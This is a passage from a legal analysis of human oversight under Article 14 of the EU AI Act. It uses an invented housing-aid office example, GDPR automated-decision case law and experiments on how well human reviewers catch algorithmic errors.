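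The capability reading also leaves a gap in deployers' duties. Krzysztof Wojdyło, a lawyer at the Polish firm Wardyński & Partners, points out in *Human oversight of AI systems* (In Principle) that no provision expressly obliges deployers to oversee their systems. Article 26(2) could mean only that, if the city sets up oversight, it must choose qualified people. Article 26(3) protects the city's freedom to organise itself, and Article 14(5) requires human verification for remote biometric identification, which suggests that such a duty is an exception. On this view, the company would have to build a system that people can oversee, but the city could leave it unsupervised.

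Wojdyło rejects this conclusion, although he regards the missing sentence as an essential defect of the Act. Article 13(3)(d) requires the provider to describe the oversight measures in the instructions for use, and Article 26(1) requires the deployer to follow those instructions. Article 27 requires some deployers to describe how they carry out oversight, which presupposes that they do. He acknowledges that the argument from the instructions is weak because a careless provider might leave oversight out of them. But Article 14(5) supports him more than he claims, because it requires the double check "in addition", which makes little sense unless some other oversight is already in place.

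On the capability reading, the company has complied with Article 14. Its users' failure would count against the company only if it showed that nobody in the reviewers' position could have done better.

### Whether oversight reduces harm

Under Article 14(2), the purpose of human oversight is to prevent or minimise risks. In ordinary usage a measure is effective if it achieves its purpose, so paragraph 2 arguably supplies the definition of effectiveness that paragraph 1 lacks. Recital 66 describes the requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, as necessary "to effectively mitigate the risks", where "effectively" clearly refers to the outcome.

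The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how the EU's own institutions use personal data, defines effective oversight by its outcomes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Oversight is effective if it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes", for instance by preventing harm or promoting fairness. The EDPS distinguishes this from "meaningful" oversight, by which it means active involvement rather than a formality. Data-protection law has its own case law on meaningful human intervention. The briefing is evidence of how a regulator thinks about the problem, but the EDPS states that it offers no legal interpretation, and it also covers automated systems that don't use AI.

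Under Article 14(2), oversight "shall aim to" prevent or minimise risks. This wording describes an effort, which counts against a strict version of the result reading. Continental lawyers distinguish a duty to make proper efforts from a duty to achieve a result. A doctor, for example, must treat a patient with care but does not promise a cure. Where the legislators wanted a guarantee in Article 14, they wrote "ensure". Under Article 14(5), the measures must ensure that nobody acts on a biometric match until two people have confirmed it. Even this guarantees only a procedure, since two people can both confirm a wrong match.

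The Act's procedure for systems that meet every requirement and still present a risk also suggests that effective oversight need not be successful. If it had to be, far fewer systems would fall under that procedure.

A milder version avoids these objections. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, read Article 14(1) as requiring oversight measures that are *capable* of achieving their risk-reducing objective, at least to a minimum degree. On this reading, the company must choose measures that can be expected to work with its likely users, but it need not promise that reviewers will catch a given share of errors.

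Under the strict version, a company whose users fail is in breach even if the cause was a quota that the city imposed on its reviewers after the sale. A company facing that rule might sensibly refuse to sell to badly run offices. It might also design the software to give reviewers as little discretion as possible, which would defeat the purpose of the article. Under the milder version, the users' failure is evidence against the company, and the company can rebut it by showing that the cause lay elsewhere.

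### Whether the overseers are in a position to act

Article 14(4) turns from the system to its overseers. The provider must supply the system so that they "are enabled", as appropriate and proportionate, to do the five things the article lists. Because the list implements the preceding paragraphs, it must serve both the capability in paragraph 1 and the aim in paragraph 2. On the conditions reading, it does this by describing the position an overseer must be in, and Article 26(2) completes the description with the deployer's duties.

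This reading gives the most precise answer about the company whose users fail, because the inspector must look for the missing condition and whoever was responsible for it. If the screen hid a document the reviewers needed, the company is at fault. If the reviewers could see everything but had two minutes for each file, the city is at fault. If all the conditions were met and the reviewers still failed, neither has broken the rule, and the family's remedy is an appeal.

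A checklist also suits this reading best, but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* warns that an organisation can complete such a list without its overseers catching any errors. How serious this weakness is depends on which conditions the list includes and how strictly one reads them. Two lists from the literature are more systematic than the Act's own.

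### Fink's markers and the conditions of Sterz and colleagues

Melanie Fink, an associate professor of European law at Leiden University, wrote the chapter on Article 14 in a commentary on the Act published in May 2026. According to Leiden University's *Human in the loop*, she organises the Act's requirements for effective oversight around three markers: the overseer's authority, comprehension of the system, and working environment. In the housing office, a reviewer has authority if she can grant aid against the recommendation without fear of reprimand. She comprehends the system if she knows what its recommendations are based on and where they tend to go wrong. Her environment includes her caseload, hours and manager. Fink also cautions that a human in the loop does not automatically make decisions safer or fairer.

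Sterz and colleagues, a team of psychologists, lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists, start from a purpose instead of a legal text. They take the main objective of oversight to be the reduction of risk and ask what must be true of a person who can reliably achieve it. They arrive at four conditions:

- Causal power: the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. Someone who can only watch lacks it, and so does someone with "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. The kind of power depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, whereas for a tool that assesses university applications it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the output and report problems to the provider.
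- Epistemic access: the overseer has sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what the system is doing, which risks exist, how she can intervene and what would follow if she did. She does not need perfect knowledge.
- Self-control: she can choose any of the courses open to her and carry it through. Severe lack of sleep takes this away, and so does a job so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering.
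- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risks, while giving proper weight to the interests of the people concerned. A racist who oversees university admissions and marks down highly ranked applicants of colour may have the other three conditions in full.

On this account, an overseer is effective if and only if she meets all four conditions. Sterz and colleagues also require the first three for moral responsibility, so they can define an effective overseer more briefly as a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. An overseer counts as effective if she is effective enough for her context, but they leave open how much is enough.

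Whether the four conditions are enough for effective oversight, as "if and only if" implies, depends on what "sufficient" means in the condition on knowledge. If it means that the reviewer knows which recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who meets all four conditions will correct them, because she can change them, is in control of herself and wants to get them right. The conditions reading and the result reading then hardly differ. If "sufficient" means only that the relevant documents are on her screen and she has had the training, she can meet all four conditions and still miss most of the errors. Sterz and colleagues defend the vagueness as deliberate, since different settings call for different amounts of knowledge. That is reasonable in a general theory, but it leaves the inspector's main question open.

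The two lists also treat working conditions differently. For Fink, the environment is a separate marker. Sterz and colleagues regard it as a cause that strengthens or weakens their four conditions, along with the system's design and the overseer's personal traits. An inspector using Fink's markers could criticise the city for giving reviewers two minutes a file. With the other list, she would also have to argue that two minutes left them without sufficient knowledge. Fink's markers, however, do not include intentions.

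### How the lists compare with the Act

Sterz and colleagues compared their conditions with the version of the Act that the European Parliament approved in 2024. The five points they quote from Article 14(4) match the text now in force, so the comparison still holds.

| Provision | Subject | Fink's marker | Condition in Sterz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14(4)(a) | Understanding and monitoring the system | Comprehension | Epistemic access |
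| Article 14(4)(b) | Awareness of automation bias | Comprehension | Epistemic access, self-control |
| Article 14(4)(c) | Interpreting the output | Comprehension | Epistemic access |
| Article 14(4)(d) | Disregarding or reversing the output | Authority | Causal power, self-control |
| Article 14(4)(e) | Intervening or stopping the system | Authority | Causal power, self-control |
| Article 26(2) | Competence and training | Comprehension | Epistemic access |
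| Article 26(2) | Authority | Authority | Causal power |
| Article 26(2) | Support | Environment | No single counterpart |

The entries for Article 14(4) in the last column come from Sterz and colleagues, who link Article 26(2) as a whole to epistemic access and causal power. The assignment of these two conditions to the separate elements of Article 26(2), and the column for Fink's markers, follow the ordinary meaning of the words. One of the team's matches is generous, because an override button gives a reviewer causal power but doesn't improve her self-control if she is exhausted.

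Providers and deployers each have duties concerning the authority of the people who oversee a system, and one can comply while the other does not. The EDPS describes a Polish case from before the Act. From 2014 to 2019, public employment services used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, each with a different level of support. Advisers had the formal power to change a classification, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or even prohibited changes. Under the Act, the provider of such software could satisfy Article 14(4)(d) because the software had a working override function, but the employment office would break Article 26(2) because its advisers lacked the authority to use that function in practice.

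### What the Act leaves out

Articles 14 and 26 say almost nothing about fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues explain that the law deals with actions, not motives, and suggest that the fines under Article 99 will encourage people to comply. But the fines fall on organisations such as the company and the city, and do not directly affect a reviewer whose manager counts closed files. Robodebt, an Australian scheme, raised automated debts against welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019. According to the EDPS, staff who were formally responsible for reviewing the debt notices processed many of them without proper review, partly because internal targets rewarded volume over accuracy. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 mentions targets, and arguing that a reviewer with a quota lacks "the necessary support" would stretch the word "support".

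A related problem is that a reviewer may have two conflicting duties. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a human resources manager who must both invite the best candidates and correct unfairness in the ranking. In the housing office, a reviewer who also had to keep spending within budget would have a similar reason to let a wrong refusal stand. Even a sensible safeguard can discourage overrides. If the city requires a written justification for every override and none for an approval, a reviewer may approve a recommendation she doubts because she cannot explain her doubt in writing.

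The Act contains almost as little on attention. Article 14(4)(b) mentions automation bias, but Sterz and colleagues observe that many other psychological effects also matter, including exhaustion and low motivation. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. The EDPS notes that US investigators criticised the company's system as well as the driver, because its design did not do enough to ensure that she was supervising. Warning her about automation bias would have met the wording of Article 14(4)(b) without solving that problem.

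Article 14(4)(c) covers interpreting the system's output but does not mention its input. Sterz and colleagues consider the input equally important, and the housing case supports their view. If the software has misread an income of €1,100 a month as €11,000, a reviewer who interprets the refusal correctly still cannot tell that it is wrong without seeing the payslip. A strict inspector could treat access to the input as part of the duty to enable overseers to detect "anomalies", but this would have been easier if the article had mentioned it.

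The last gap is that Article 14(4) addresses overseers relying on the system too much, in point (b), but not relying on it too little. Sterz and colleagues note that people who distrust a system, or have too much confidence in themselves, override correct outputs. Article 14(4)(d) lets the reviewer reverse any recommendation, including a correct one.

### When reviewers add errors

The earlier example, in which reviewers catch 180 of the 300 errors (60%) and leave 120, assumed that they never overturn a correct recommendation. If they wrongly overturn 4% of the 5,700 correct recommendations each month, they create 228 new errors. The city then makes 348 errors, 48 more than it would have made without the reviewers.

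| Right recommendations wrongly overturned | New errors | Errors missed | Total after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| 1% | 57 | 120 | 177 |
| 3% | 171 | 120 | 291 |
| About 3.2% | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| 4% | 228 | 120 | 348 |

Review reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more wrong recommendations than she overturns right ones. In this example she corrects 180, so she must overturn fewer than 180 of the 5,700 right recommendations, or about 3.2%. The threshold is so low because right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, which means she must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a right one. If she overturns 60% of the wrong recommendations and 4% of the right ones, she is only 15 times as likely, and review adds errors. These percentages are illustrative, and only experiments can show how real reviewers perform.

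The capability reading is satisfied even when the reviewers end up with 348 errors, because they had a system that people could oversee. If a team in another city used the same software and finished with 177 errors, that would be about the best available proof that people can oversee it effectively, and the first city would be responsible for its 348.

On the result reading, oversight is effective at 177 errors and ineffective at 348. The answer is less clear at 291, because six people working for a month have reduced errors by a net nine, which few people would call minimising.

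On the conditions reading, the total does not directly decide whether oversight was effective. If the conditions are read loosely, the reviewers' oversight was effective even with a total of 348, because they had the documents, the button and the training. If the conditions are read strictly, "sufficient" knowledge means enough to tell right recommendations from wrong ones, and reviewers who overturned 228 right recommendations cannot have had it.

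The result reading looks the most demanding of the three, but if the test is whether review improves on the software alone, a company could breach Article 14 by improving its software. Suppose that the reviewers still catch 60% of the errors and wrongly overturn 2% of the right recommendations. With the present software, they reduce 300 errors to 234. The company then improves the software so that only 120 recommendations are wrong. The same reviewers now miss 48 errors and create about 118, for a total of about 166. Applicants are better off than before, but review now increases the number of errors instead of reducing it.

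The total also doesn't show who bears the errors. With a 60% catch rate and 4% wrong overrides, the reviewers miss 60 of the 150 errors in the minority's files and create 34 new ones, so the group's errors fall to 94 and its error rate drops from 15% to 9.4%. Among the other 5,000 applicants, they miss 60 errors and create 194, so errors rise from 150 to 254 and the error rate from 3% to 5.1%. Someone who judges oversight by total harm would call it ineffective. Corrêa and colleagues, who see oversight partly as a means to fairness, would give some weight to the narrower gap, although more than a quarter of the narrowing comes from other applicants being worse off.

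The type of error matters as well, because Article 14(2) is concerned with harm to people's rights, not mistakes in general. Suppose the software recommends 2,000 refusals, of which 200 are wrong, and 4,000 grants, of which 100 are wrong. The reviewers still catch 60% of errors and wrongly overturn 4% of correct recommendations. If they check every file, they miss 80 wrong refusals and turn 156 correct grants into refusals, so wrongful refusals rise from 200 to 236. If they check only the refusals, wrongful refusals fall to 80. Wrongful grants rise from 100 to 172, which costs the city money but leaves no family homeless. The reviewers are no more skilled in the second case, but by the standard of Article 14(2) their work is now clearly effective. The company could specify this measure in its instructions, though a provider that looked only at the overall error rate might never consider it.

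A more basic objection to judging oversight by counting errors is that a human reviewer can do more than check outputs. In a podcast interview that Leiden University summarises, Fink distinguishes roles for the human that concern the output, the process and accountability. She argues that people are not very good at double-checking the accuracy of an algorithm's output but can listen to the person affected, who is entitled to be heard. By that standard, a reviewer who rings each family before refusing it aid has done something valuable even if her error rate is no better than the software's. But Article 14(2) measures oversight by risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A hearing counts by that measure where the right at stake is a right to fair procedure, but it cannot make up for 36 additional families who wrongly go without aid.

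The conditions reading fits Article 14 best overall. It explains the long list in paragraph 4, which a pure result rule would not need, and it follows the division of work between Articles 14 and 26. But it is useful only if results count as evidence of whether the conditions are present. Sterz and colleagues derive their four conditions from the goal of reducing risk, and the EDPS likewise defines effectiveness by outcomes and recommends the same conditions as the way to achieve them. If the conditions appear to be in place and the reviewers still add errors, the most likely explanation is that one of the conditions is missing.

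Timing is therefore decisive for the company that did everything but whose users failed. On the day of sale, it can rely on the measures it chose if it had good reason to expect them to work. Afterwards, both the company and the city must keep monitoring the system. Once both know from a check of past files that review is adding 48 errors a month, the company can no longer claim that its original measures are enough. It would have to change the screen, the training material or the instructions, for example by limiting review to refusals.

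## Using the case law on automated decisions as a guide

Inspectors judging whether reviewers can really correct a system can draw on rulings under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general law on personal data. Since 2018 the GDPR has restricted decisions in which no person is really involved, so courts and regulators have had to work out when a person's involvement is real and when it is a formality. These rulings do not interpret the AI Act, but they show what evidence judges look for when an organisation points to a human reviewer in its defence.

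### Article 22 GDPR and meaningful involvement

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Article 22(2) allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them and lays down safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

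Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation could avoid it if an employee's glance at the screen counted as human involvement. The EU's data protection authorities ruled this out in joint guidelines, which require the organisation to ensure that oversight is meaningful rather than token and is carried out by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Course slides on Zwenneblog (2022) quote a further passage, under which a decision is not solely automated if a person assesses the process and takes other factors into account in the final decision.

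The Dutch data protection authority has built on these guidelines. It consulted on a draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), and published the final guidance that July. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the people who assess a case must consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use. A housing reviewer would therefore need access to more information than the software used.

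*Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a commentary by the German lawyer Thomas Helbing, counts the power to change the result only if the reviewer actually uses it. This cannot mean that she must change every result, since a reviewer who examines and confirms a correct recommendation has also done her job. But an organisation whose reviewers never change anything will find it hard to prove that they examine anything.

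### SCHUFA: a score on which the lender relies

The leading judgment on Article 22 is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA calculates scores that predict, for example, how likely a person is to repay a loan, based on how people with similar characteristics have behaved. When OQ asked about her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

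The Court held that the score itself was a decision under Article 22, because "decision" has a broad meaning that includes the result of calculating a probability. The calculation was automated, and the score affected OQ significantly because, as the German court had found, a low score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". The score therefore played a "determining role". If only the bank's refusal had counted, people in OQ's position would have lost protection, because the agency would not have had to explain the score and the bank would not have been able to. The Court also described Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

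The Court did not examine what the bank's loan officers did with the score. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how lenders use scores. If a lender's staff regularly looked beyond the score, a court could reach a different result, but the Court did not say what percentage counts as "almost all".

The software company in the housing example could not rely on the argument that its product only makes recommendations, because SCHUFA lost with a similar one. But the gap in protection that concerned the Court is smaller here. The city runs the software and takes the final decision, so an applicant can question one organisation about both. The recommendation would most clearly count as a decision itself if the reviewers routinely followed it.

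### Uber and Ola: reviewers without evidence

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave three linked judgments in drivers' cases against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. One concerned three drivers in the United Kingdom and one in Portugal whose Uber accounts had been deactivated on suspicion of fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber argued that its software only flagged suspicious behaviour, and that two risk-team employees then examined the case under set protocols.

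On paper, this was more human review than the housing office provides, where one person handles each file. Turner (2023), who assisted the drivers' side, reports that the court still found it was not much more than "a purely symbolic act" and overturned the lower court on this point. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court had no examples or numbers of cases in which the risk team had spoken to a blocked driver and decided on the basis of that conversation. Three of the four drivers succeeded, so the finding did not automatically extend to every deactivation.

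(WageIndicator's summary ends by stating that all the cases involved meaningful human intervention. This contradicts its own account of the reasoning, and also Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), which records that the court rejected Uber's defence.)

The other two judgments concerned access to information. *Uber & Ola found to violate drivers' rights* (Lomas, 2023) lists assigning rides, calculating prices and fraud probability scores, and rating drivers among the practices that met the test for automated decisions. WageIndicator reports that the court in the Uber access case required information complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision or challenge it. Eurofound adds that the companies could not use trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining a decision.

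The Dutch data protection authority went further in August 2026 and fined Uber €824,990,000. The French authority, CNIL, which cooperated in the case, says in *Automated decisions* (2026) that it began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's systems had temporarily suspended drivers on suspicion of fraud and permanently removed them for persistently low ratings, both without human involvement, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations and said it would appeal, according to Newsbeast's *Πρόστιμο 825 εκατ. ευρώ στην Uber για αυτοματοποιημένες διακοπές συνεργασίας με οδηγούς*. It also maintains that people are now involved in these decisions, according to Biçer's *Dutch data regulator fines Uber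 nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions* (2026).

The fine does little to clarify the difference between real and token review, because the authority found no review at all. A collective action now before the Dutch courts, *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, could be more instructive. The claimants argue that Uber's automated pay-setting and ride allocation breach Article 22. A person probably could not approve each ride in time, so a court that agreed with the claimants would have to consider whether any other form of human control is enough.

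### Passenger data: criteria for the reviewers

In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), decided in June 2022, the Court of Justice ruled on the Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive, under which authorities automatically screen airline passengers' booking data to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* explains that staff must individually review every positive match "by non-automated means". The Court held that the powers under the directive must stay within what is strictly necessary, according to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022).

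The Court also required Member States to lay down clear, precise and objective criteria that allow their agents to verify a match, as *A Directive altered beyond recognition* sets out. After the procedure, the person concerned must be able to decide with full knowledge of the relevant facts whether to go to court.

This ruling is the closest to Article 14, because it sets conditions for a whole system of review before anyone reviews a particular match. Under comparable criteria, reviewers at the housing office might have to compare the recorded income with the payslip and phone the applicant about any unexplained gap. The criteria would also help a reviewer who doubts a recommendation to justify overriding it.

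Other parts of the judgment are harder to apply to the AI Act. In *Court ruling on passenger data*, Patrick Breyer, a Member of the European Parliament who campaigned against the scheme, reads the judgment as prohibiting black-box machine learning for assigning risk values to passengers. The AI Act permits and regulates machine learning in high-risk systems, so an inspector could not fail the housing software on that ground alone.

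### What carries over to the AI Act

Under Article 22 GDPR, a court reviews a past decision about one person, whereas an inspector applying Article 14 of the AI Act assesses whether people can oversee a product. The GDPR duty falls on the organisation responsible for the decision, here the city, while Article 14 binds the software company, which may never see an applicant's file. The case law is therefore a closer guide to the deployer's duties in Article 26(2) than to Article 14. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, also notes that data protection law and the AI Act provide for human intervention "in different contexts".

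Once reviewers are meaningfully involved, Article 22(1) of the GDPR no longer applies, however many mistakes they make, but Article 14 of the AI Act still does. Even if national law authorised the city to decide housing claims without any reviewer, people would still have to be able to oversee the software.

With those limits, four criteria from the case law and guidance are useful under the AI Act:

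- **Authority** carries over almost unchanged. Article 26(2) requires it expressly, and a court would treat a reviewer who needs her manager's permission to reverse a refusal with suspicion under either law.
- **Access to the file** carries over to the provider, which has to design a screen on which the reviewer can see the applicant's documents. The data protection guidance goes further by calling for factors the algorithm did not use. Article 14(4) does not mention these, but the company can leave room for them, for example by letting a reviewer add a new document to the file.
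- **Time** appears in neither article. The EDPS, in its 2025 paper on human oversight, asks organisations to give reviewers sufficient time. Its checklist adds a maximum workload per shift and no other tasks during oversight. These are good practice rather than law, but they give an inspector something concrete to look for under the word "support" in Article 26(2).
- **Actual changes of outcome** carry over only as evidence, and the same figure can point in opposite directions. Under the GDPR, frequent overrides help the city to show that its reviewers are involved. Under the AI Act, they may show that the software is poor. The EDPS checklist warns that a system that needs frequent intervention to work properly should not be in use until its designers have dealt with the risks.

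The EDPS paper also proposes a "presumption of automation by default" for cases where reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, to avoid arguments over whether a decision was "solely" automated. The organisation would treat the system as if it were acting alone and set up effective oversight accordingly. The paper's example is Durham's police force, which used an algorithm from 2017 to assess the risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say on each suspect but frequently followed the algorithm.

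The EDPS presumption would suit the housing office, although it is not a legal rule. The paper's example, a welfare system that should alert a person when income records conflict with declared income, is close to the city's. But the GDPR cannot fill every gap in the AI Act. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) finds that both laws neglect the quality of human oversight and the role of overseers in governance.

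### Whether the housing reviewers are meaningfully involved

How often reviewers follow a system's recommendations is one piece of evidence of whether they use their own judgement. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS, which cites the audit, acknowledges that this may reflect trust in the tool but sees reason to question whether the officers used their own judgement.

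The same figure would prove very little in the housing office. The table compares four invented teams of reviewers, each handling the city's applications for one month. The last team is the one that added errors overall in the earlier example.

| Team | Wrong recommendations corrected | Right recommendations overturned | Recommendations followed | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 300 |
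| Makes no mistakes | 300 | 0 | 95% | 0 |
| Overturns one in twenty at random | 15 | 285 | 95% | 570 |
| Earlier example | 180 | 228 | 93.2% | 348 |

The perfect team and the random team both follow 95% of the recommendations. Looking only at refusals does not help much. Of the 2,000 recommended refusals in the earlier example, 200 are wrong, so a perfect team would follow 1,800. The team in the last row would follow 1,808. If "almost all cases" in SCHUFA meant a fixed percentage, the two teams would almost certainly get the same answer.

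To tell the teams apart, the city needs files for which it knows the right answer. Experienced caseworkers could decide a few hundred applications without seeing the recommendation, and the city could compare their decisions with the reviewers'. The EDPS checklist includes similar measures, such as periodically testing staff without the system and simulating anomalies.

The six reviewers' involvement would probably count as meaningful under Article 22 if they performed like the team in the last row. They are trained, can see the applicants' documents and can reverse the recommendation, which they do 408 times a month. The city could therefore produce the kind of examples that were missing in the Uber case. This assumes that the reviewers can override the recommendation without anyone's permission.

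The weak point in the city's case is the 7.2 minutes per file. If the logs showed that reviewers approved most refusals within seconds, or had never contacted an applicant, the city would be in much the same position as Uber. Even if the city passed the Article 22 test, its reviewers would still be adding 48 errors a month, which counts against the city on any reading of "effective" that considers results.

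If the reviewers checked only the refusals, which reduced wrongful refusals in the earlier example, they would have 21.6 minutes for each one, but nobody would look at the 4,000 grants a month. Article 22(1) can also apply to favourable decisions, and a grant can be too small. The city would need a national law that authorises automated grants and lays down safeguards, because a benefits office could hardly rely on contract or on freely given consent.

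Without such a law, the reviewers would have to look at the grants too. If they spent two minutes on each grant, they would have 17.6 minutes for each refusal. Two minutes might be enough to compare the income on a payslip with the figure the software used, but it would be hard to defend as meaningful review of a family's whole file.

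## Checking the legal test against experiments on human overseers

An inspector can tell from the city's records whether reviewers have the documents, the authority and the time per file that the law expects. Finding out what reviewers achieve with them requires measurement. Researchers have measured whether overseers notice wrong outputs, whether their overrides leave fewer errors than the system alone, and whether they reduce discrimination or add to it. Overseers can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

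### Noticing wrong outputs

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could detect errors in an AI coding agent's work. Its 36 participants, who had at least basic knowledge of Python, each supervised the agent through six short tasks. The researchers set in advance that two tasks would have correct code, two would have an error that made the automatic checks fail, and two would have a hidden error that passed the checks. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions.

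Participants readily identified the faults that made the checks fail, but they fixed only 28 of 71 hidden errors (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where the hidden error remained, the participant rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. A reviewer's assurance that a file is in order is therefore weak evidence that the file has no errors.

A wrong refusal of housing aid resembles a hidden error, because nothing on the screen marks it as wrong. If the city's reviewers caught 39% of the 300 errors and never overturned a correct recommendation, about 180 wrong decisions would still go out every month. The city's detection rate will not be exactly 39%, since detection in the experiment ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. It could well be lower, because two thirds of the programming tasks contained an error, compared with one in twenty of the city's files, and people who rarely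 see errors have less reason to look for them.

The experiment also gives some indication of when people notice hidden errors. Beginners resolved 17% of them and advanced programmers 57%, although these groups had only six and seven members. People who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than others, which suggests that the city should prioritize knowledge of housing rules over familiarity with AI. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so the gap does not prove that longer review improves detection.

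Alertness seemed to fade quickly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden errors that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but if they are roughly right, the city's reviewers will usually have relaxed again by the time the next wrong recommendation arrives.

Detection rose from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had performed. There was no comparison group without this feedback, so practice may explain part of the rise. An article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor algorithmic advice, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of use. Learning which of their own decisions were wrong may help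 people more than learning how the system works, but neither experiment isolates that effect.

### Overriding without adding errors

Early experiments on this question used risk scores like those courts consult about defendants. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises the best-known one, which Green and Chen published in 2019. The score did not improve the accuracy of participants' decisions, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them. The book also mentions a 2018 study by Stevenson, who found that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their earlier habits. It also reports that dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

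A later meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, made it possible to judge how general such results are. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published it in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2024. It covered 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. According to MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), the combinations often performed worse in decision tasks than the better of the two alone, but showed promise in creative tasks. MIT Sloan also reports that combinations were most likely to succeed where people alone outperformed the AI.

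This finding is less damaging to Article 14 than it first appears, because the meta-analysis and the article use different comparisons. Suppose the city's caseworkers would make 200 errors a month without software, the software alone makes 300, and the two together make 250. By the meta-analysis's standard, the combination fails because the caseworkers do better alone. Article 14(2) aims to reduce the risk from the software, and the caseworkers do that by cutting its errors from 300 to 250.

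The harder case is software that is better than its overseers. The psychology magazine article In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* illustrates it with an invented diagnostic tool that is right in 90% of cases, overseen by doctors who are right in 80%, and wonders how often the doctors could tell the tool's mistakes from its correct answers. The same calculation for the housing office shows why this is difficult. Assume that reviewers working alone would get 10% of files wrong, twice the software's rate, and that their mistakes are unrelated to the software's:

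| | Reviewer would be right | Reviewer would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software right (5,700 files) | 5,130 | 570 |
| Software wrong (300 files) | 270 | 30 |

The reviewer and the software disagree on 840 files, and the reviewer is right in only 270 of them (32%). If she overrides the software whenever she disagrees, the city ends up with 600 errors instead of the software's 300. Now suppose she overrides only when she has found something definite, such as a payslip that contradicts the recorded income, and that this happens in half of the 270 files where she is right and a tenth of the 570 where the software is right. She then corrects 135 errors and adds 57, which leaves 222. A less accurate person can therefore improve a more accurate system, provided she can tell which of her disagreements rest on information that the software lacked or misread.

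People do not reliably make this distinction by themselves. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment on hiring and lending that the European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, ran with professionals in Italy and Germany. The researchers first had 528 members of the public, who served as the applicants, do timed sums and decide how much of a loan to repay, then trained software to predict the results from personal details. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

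About 460 of the professionals decided without AI. Another 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality, and 477 saw recommendations from a "generic" model that did. Most participants would have earned significantly more by following either model throughout. Yet even when an applicant's overall grade was two points better, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The groups with AI therefore earned no more than the group without it. In follow-up interviews, participants asked for guidance on when to override and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right.

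### Reducing discrimination or adding to it

In the same experiment, the professionals' reluctance to follow the software did not protect applicants from discrimination. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared but the preference for Germans remained. With the generic model, which favoured men and to a lesser extent Germans, their choices disadvantaged women and Italians, although the researchers had told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. The European Commission's (2025) summary of the study concludes that human oversight alone is "insufficient to prevent discrimination" and may even perpetuate it.

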